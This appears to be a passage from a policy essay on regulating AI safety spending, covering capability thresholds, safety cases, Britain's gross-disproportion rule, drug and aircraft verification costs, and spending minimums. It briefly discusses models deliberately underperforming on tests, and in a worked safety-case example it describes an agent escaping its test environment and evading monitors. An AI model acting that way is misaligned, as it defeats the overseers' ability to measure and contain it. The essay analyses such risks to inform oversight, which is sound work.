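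OpenAI's experience this summer shows how a capability threshold can lead a company to spend on safety. Once OpenAI had evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it applied its strictest security controls to the model. Many Astra jobs had to wait until OpenAI had upgraded the systems they ran on, and it moved safety and alignment work to the upgraded systems first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The changes caused significant costs and delays. Some of the spending followed the Hugging Face attack rather than the threshold, but OpenAI didn't start with a percentage in either case.

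Thresholds work only if someone notices that a model has crossed one. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule it out, so a threshold needs a wide safety margin. A company could also train its model to underperform on the relevant test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of it.

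OpenAI wants the government to make rules of this kind binding. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on the company's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation".

### Safety cases

Once a company reaches a threshold that requires it to act, it would use a safety case to show that it has done enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument, and regulators or auditors look for flaws in it.

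Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent will escape from its test environment less than once in a million runs. It could break the claim into three parts:

- The agent tries to escape in at most 1 run in 1,000.
- The environment fails to contain at most 1 attempt in 100.
- The monitors miss at most 1 escape in 10 before it does harm.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in a million. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3,000 ordinary runs, 300 deliberate escape attempts and 30 planted escapes, all without a failure. At $50 each, these 3,330 trials cost about $167,000, whereas testing the whole claim directly would take 3 million runs and cost $150 million.

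The saving depends on the three parts failing independently. A model capable enough to escape the environment may also be able to evade the monitors, in which case the real risk could be far higher than one in a million. The developer also has only 95% confidence in each part, which guarantees only about 85% confidence in all three together. A reviewer should spend most of their time on the independence assumption, but a spending rule would give nobody a reason to examine it.

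OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

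The accompanying guidelines list practices but set no spending amounts. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, keep its reasoning hidden from the program that grades it, and block further progress if the model recognises tests too often. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

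By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can review its decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe a very different system, in which governments set the acceptable risk, employ experts and outside auditors to assess the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims turn out to be false. Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers partly because they doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate models themselves.

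### Britain's gross-disproportion rule

Thresholds and safety cases both leave open how safe is safe enough. British law answers this with a test from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by the collapse of a roadway that his employer had not shored up. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same test to most workplaces, and the employer has to prove that it did enough.

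As a formula, a company must take a precaution unless

cost > D × expected harm avoided

where D is greater than 1. The law gives no fixed value. For a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator suggested up to 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public.

In the earlier example of a company that might cause a $100 billion disaster, the rule changes the required budget as follows.

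| Value of D | Required budget | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | $279 million | 0.14% |
| 3 | $438 million | 0.05% |
| 10 | $612 million | 0.01% |

The rule counts harm to everyone, so its result is the same even for a company that would pay only a tenth of the damages and would otherwise spend nothing. It also counts precautions that would not appear in a safety budget. For example, a developer might choose an algorithm that is ten times less efficient because its reasoning is easier to monitor. Under a minimum share, the extra compute would probably count as capability research and make the company look worse.

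Someone has to estimate the harm avoided, which is hard for AI. A mining engineer can use a century of data on roof collapses, but an AI developer has to guess how much a month of red-teaming reduces the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule has the same problem. Under it, outside assessors would keep the existential risk from each company below a ceiling, such as 1% per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). Spread evenly over the month, a 1% risk is nearly 14,000 times the limit US regulators set for aircraft, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The group chose such a high ceiling because it doubts that American companies could do much better while staying ahead of China. It also expects companies to pressure assessors to give low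 estimates.

### What drug and aircraft makers spend

Drug companies spend far more than a third of their development budgets on trials. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) uses confidential figures from ten companies to estimate a cost of about $1.4 billion per approved drug, including the cost of drugs that failed. Human trials accounted for $965 million of this, or 69%. Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises the total to $2.6 billion and lowers the trials' share to 57%, because the laboratory work comes first and ties up money for longer.

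American law requires drug companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, but no regulator told them to spend 69%. The cost depends on what it takes to get that evidence. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) examined 138 trials behind 59 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. The median trial cost $19 million. Some trials of drugs for rare diseases, with 15 patients or fewer and no comparison group, cost less than $5 million, while one large comparison with an existing treatment cost an estimated $347 million. A quota based on the average would have required pointless spending on the small trials and far too little on the large one.

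Aircraft software follows a similar pattern. The DO-178C standard, which American and European regulators accept, sorts software by the worst thing its failure could cause. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification. The number drops to 26 if a failure would have only minor effects, and to zero if it would not affect safety. In the catastrophic category, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes many more tests than running every line of code.

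As a rule of thumb, engineers commonly say that verification takes half or more of the cost of the most critical software, but manufacturers rarely publish accounts that would confirm this. The standard sets no budget, so a company that finds a cheaper way to meet the objectives keeps the savings.

These percentages are a poor guide to what AI companies should spend. Drug trials test both whether a medicine works and whether it is safe, so part of the 69% corresponds to capability evaluation. More importantly, drug and aircraft regulators know what evidence to ask for. AI regulators could require evidence too, but they would first need tests that predict how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences.

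### A minimum combined with a required result

The best argument for a modest minimum is that it could fund the tests and methods that next year's safety cases will need. Requiring a safety case leads a company to fund evidence about the model it wants to train or release now, and the AI Futures Project warns that such rules may neglect long-run research.

A spending minimum and a requirement to produce safety evidence can call for different amounts, so it matters how the two rules fit together. Suppose a developer uses $1 billion of compute per year and has to spend at least 5% of it, or $50 million, on safety. The required evidence costs $20 million in a year when no model crosses a dangerous threshold and $120 million in a year when one does.

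| | Quiet year | Threshold year |
|---|---|---|
| Required evidence alone | $20 million | $120 million |
| Evidence counts towards the 5% minimum | $50 million | $120 million |
| The 5% is for research on top of the evidence | $70 million | $170 million |

If spending on evidence counts towards the minimum, long-run research gets $30 million in the quiet year and possibly nothing in the dangerous year. Keeping the two kinds of spending separate protects the research. Developers can then also be required to publish the research without revealing their tests of unreleased products.

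A high minimum would work less well in this combination. If the developer spent $600 million on research and a third of that had to go to safety, the minimum would be $200 million in both years. The evidence requirement would never raise its safety budget above that, and managers could come to treat spending the $200 million as their whole obligation.

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* suggests another combination, in which regulators set a threshold for automated AI research in advance. If the research crossed it, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff from the risky work to serving customers, making the research safer, or helping society withstand failures. Companies would give up nothing while the risk stayed low, but safety researchers would get little extra compute until the risk was already high, and Gan's simulations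 suggest that extra compute helps less by then.

The AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum of 5 to 20% now, mainly to work out the publication rules. It would raise the share only if the work was producing safety progress without too much capability progress. A 5% minimum would require little change from Anthropic, whose safety work took roughly 4% of all its compute in July 2026, though unpublished work wouldn't count under the group's proposal.
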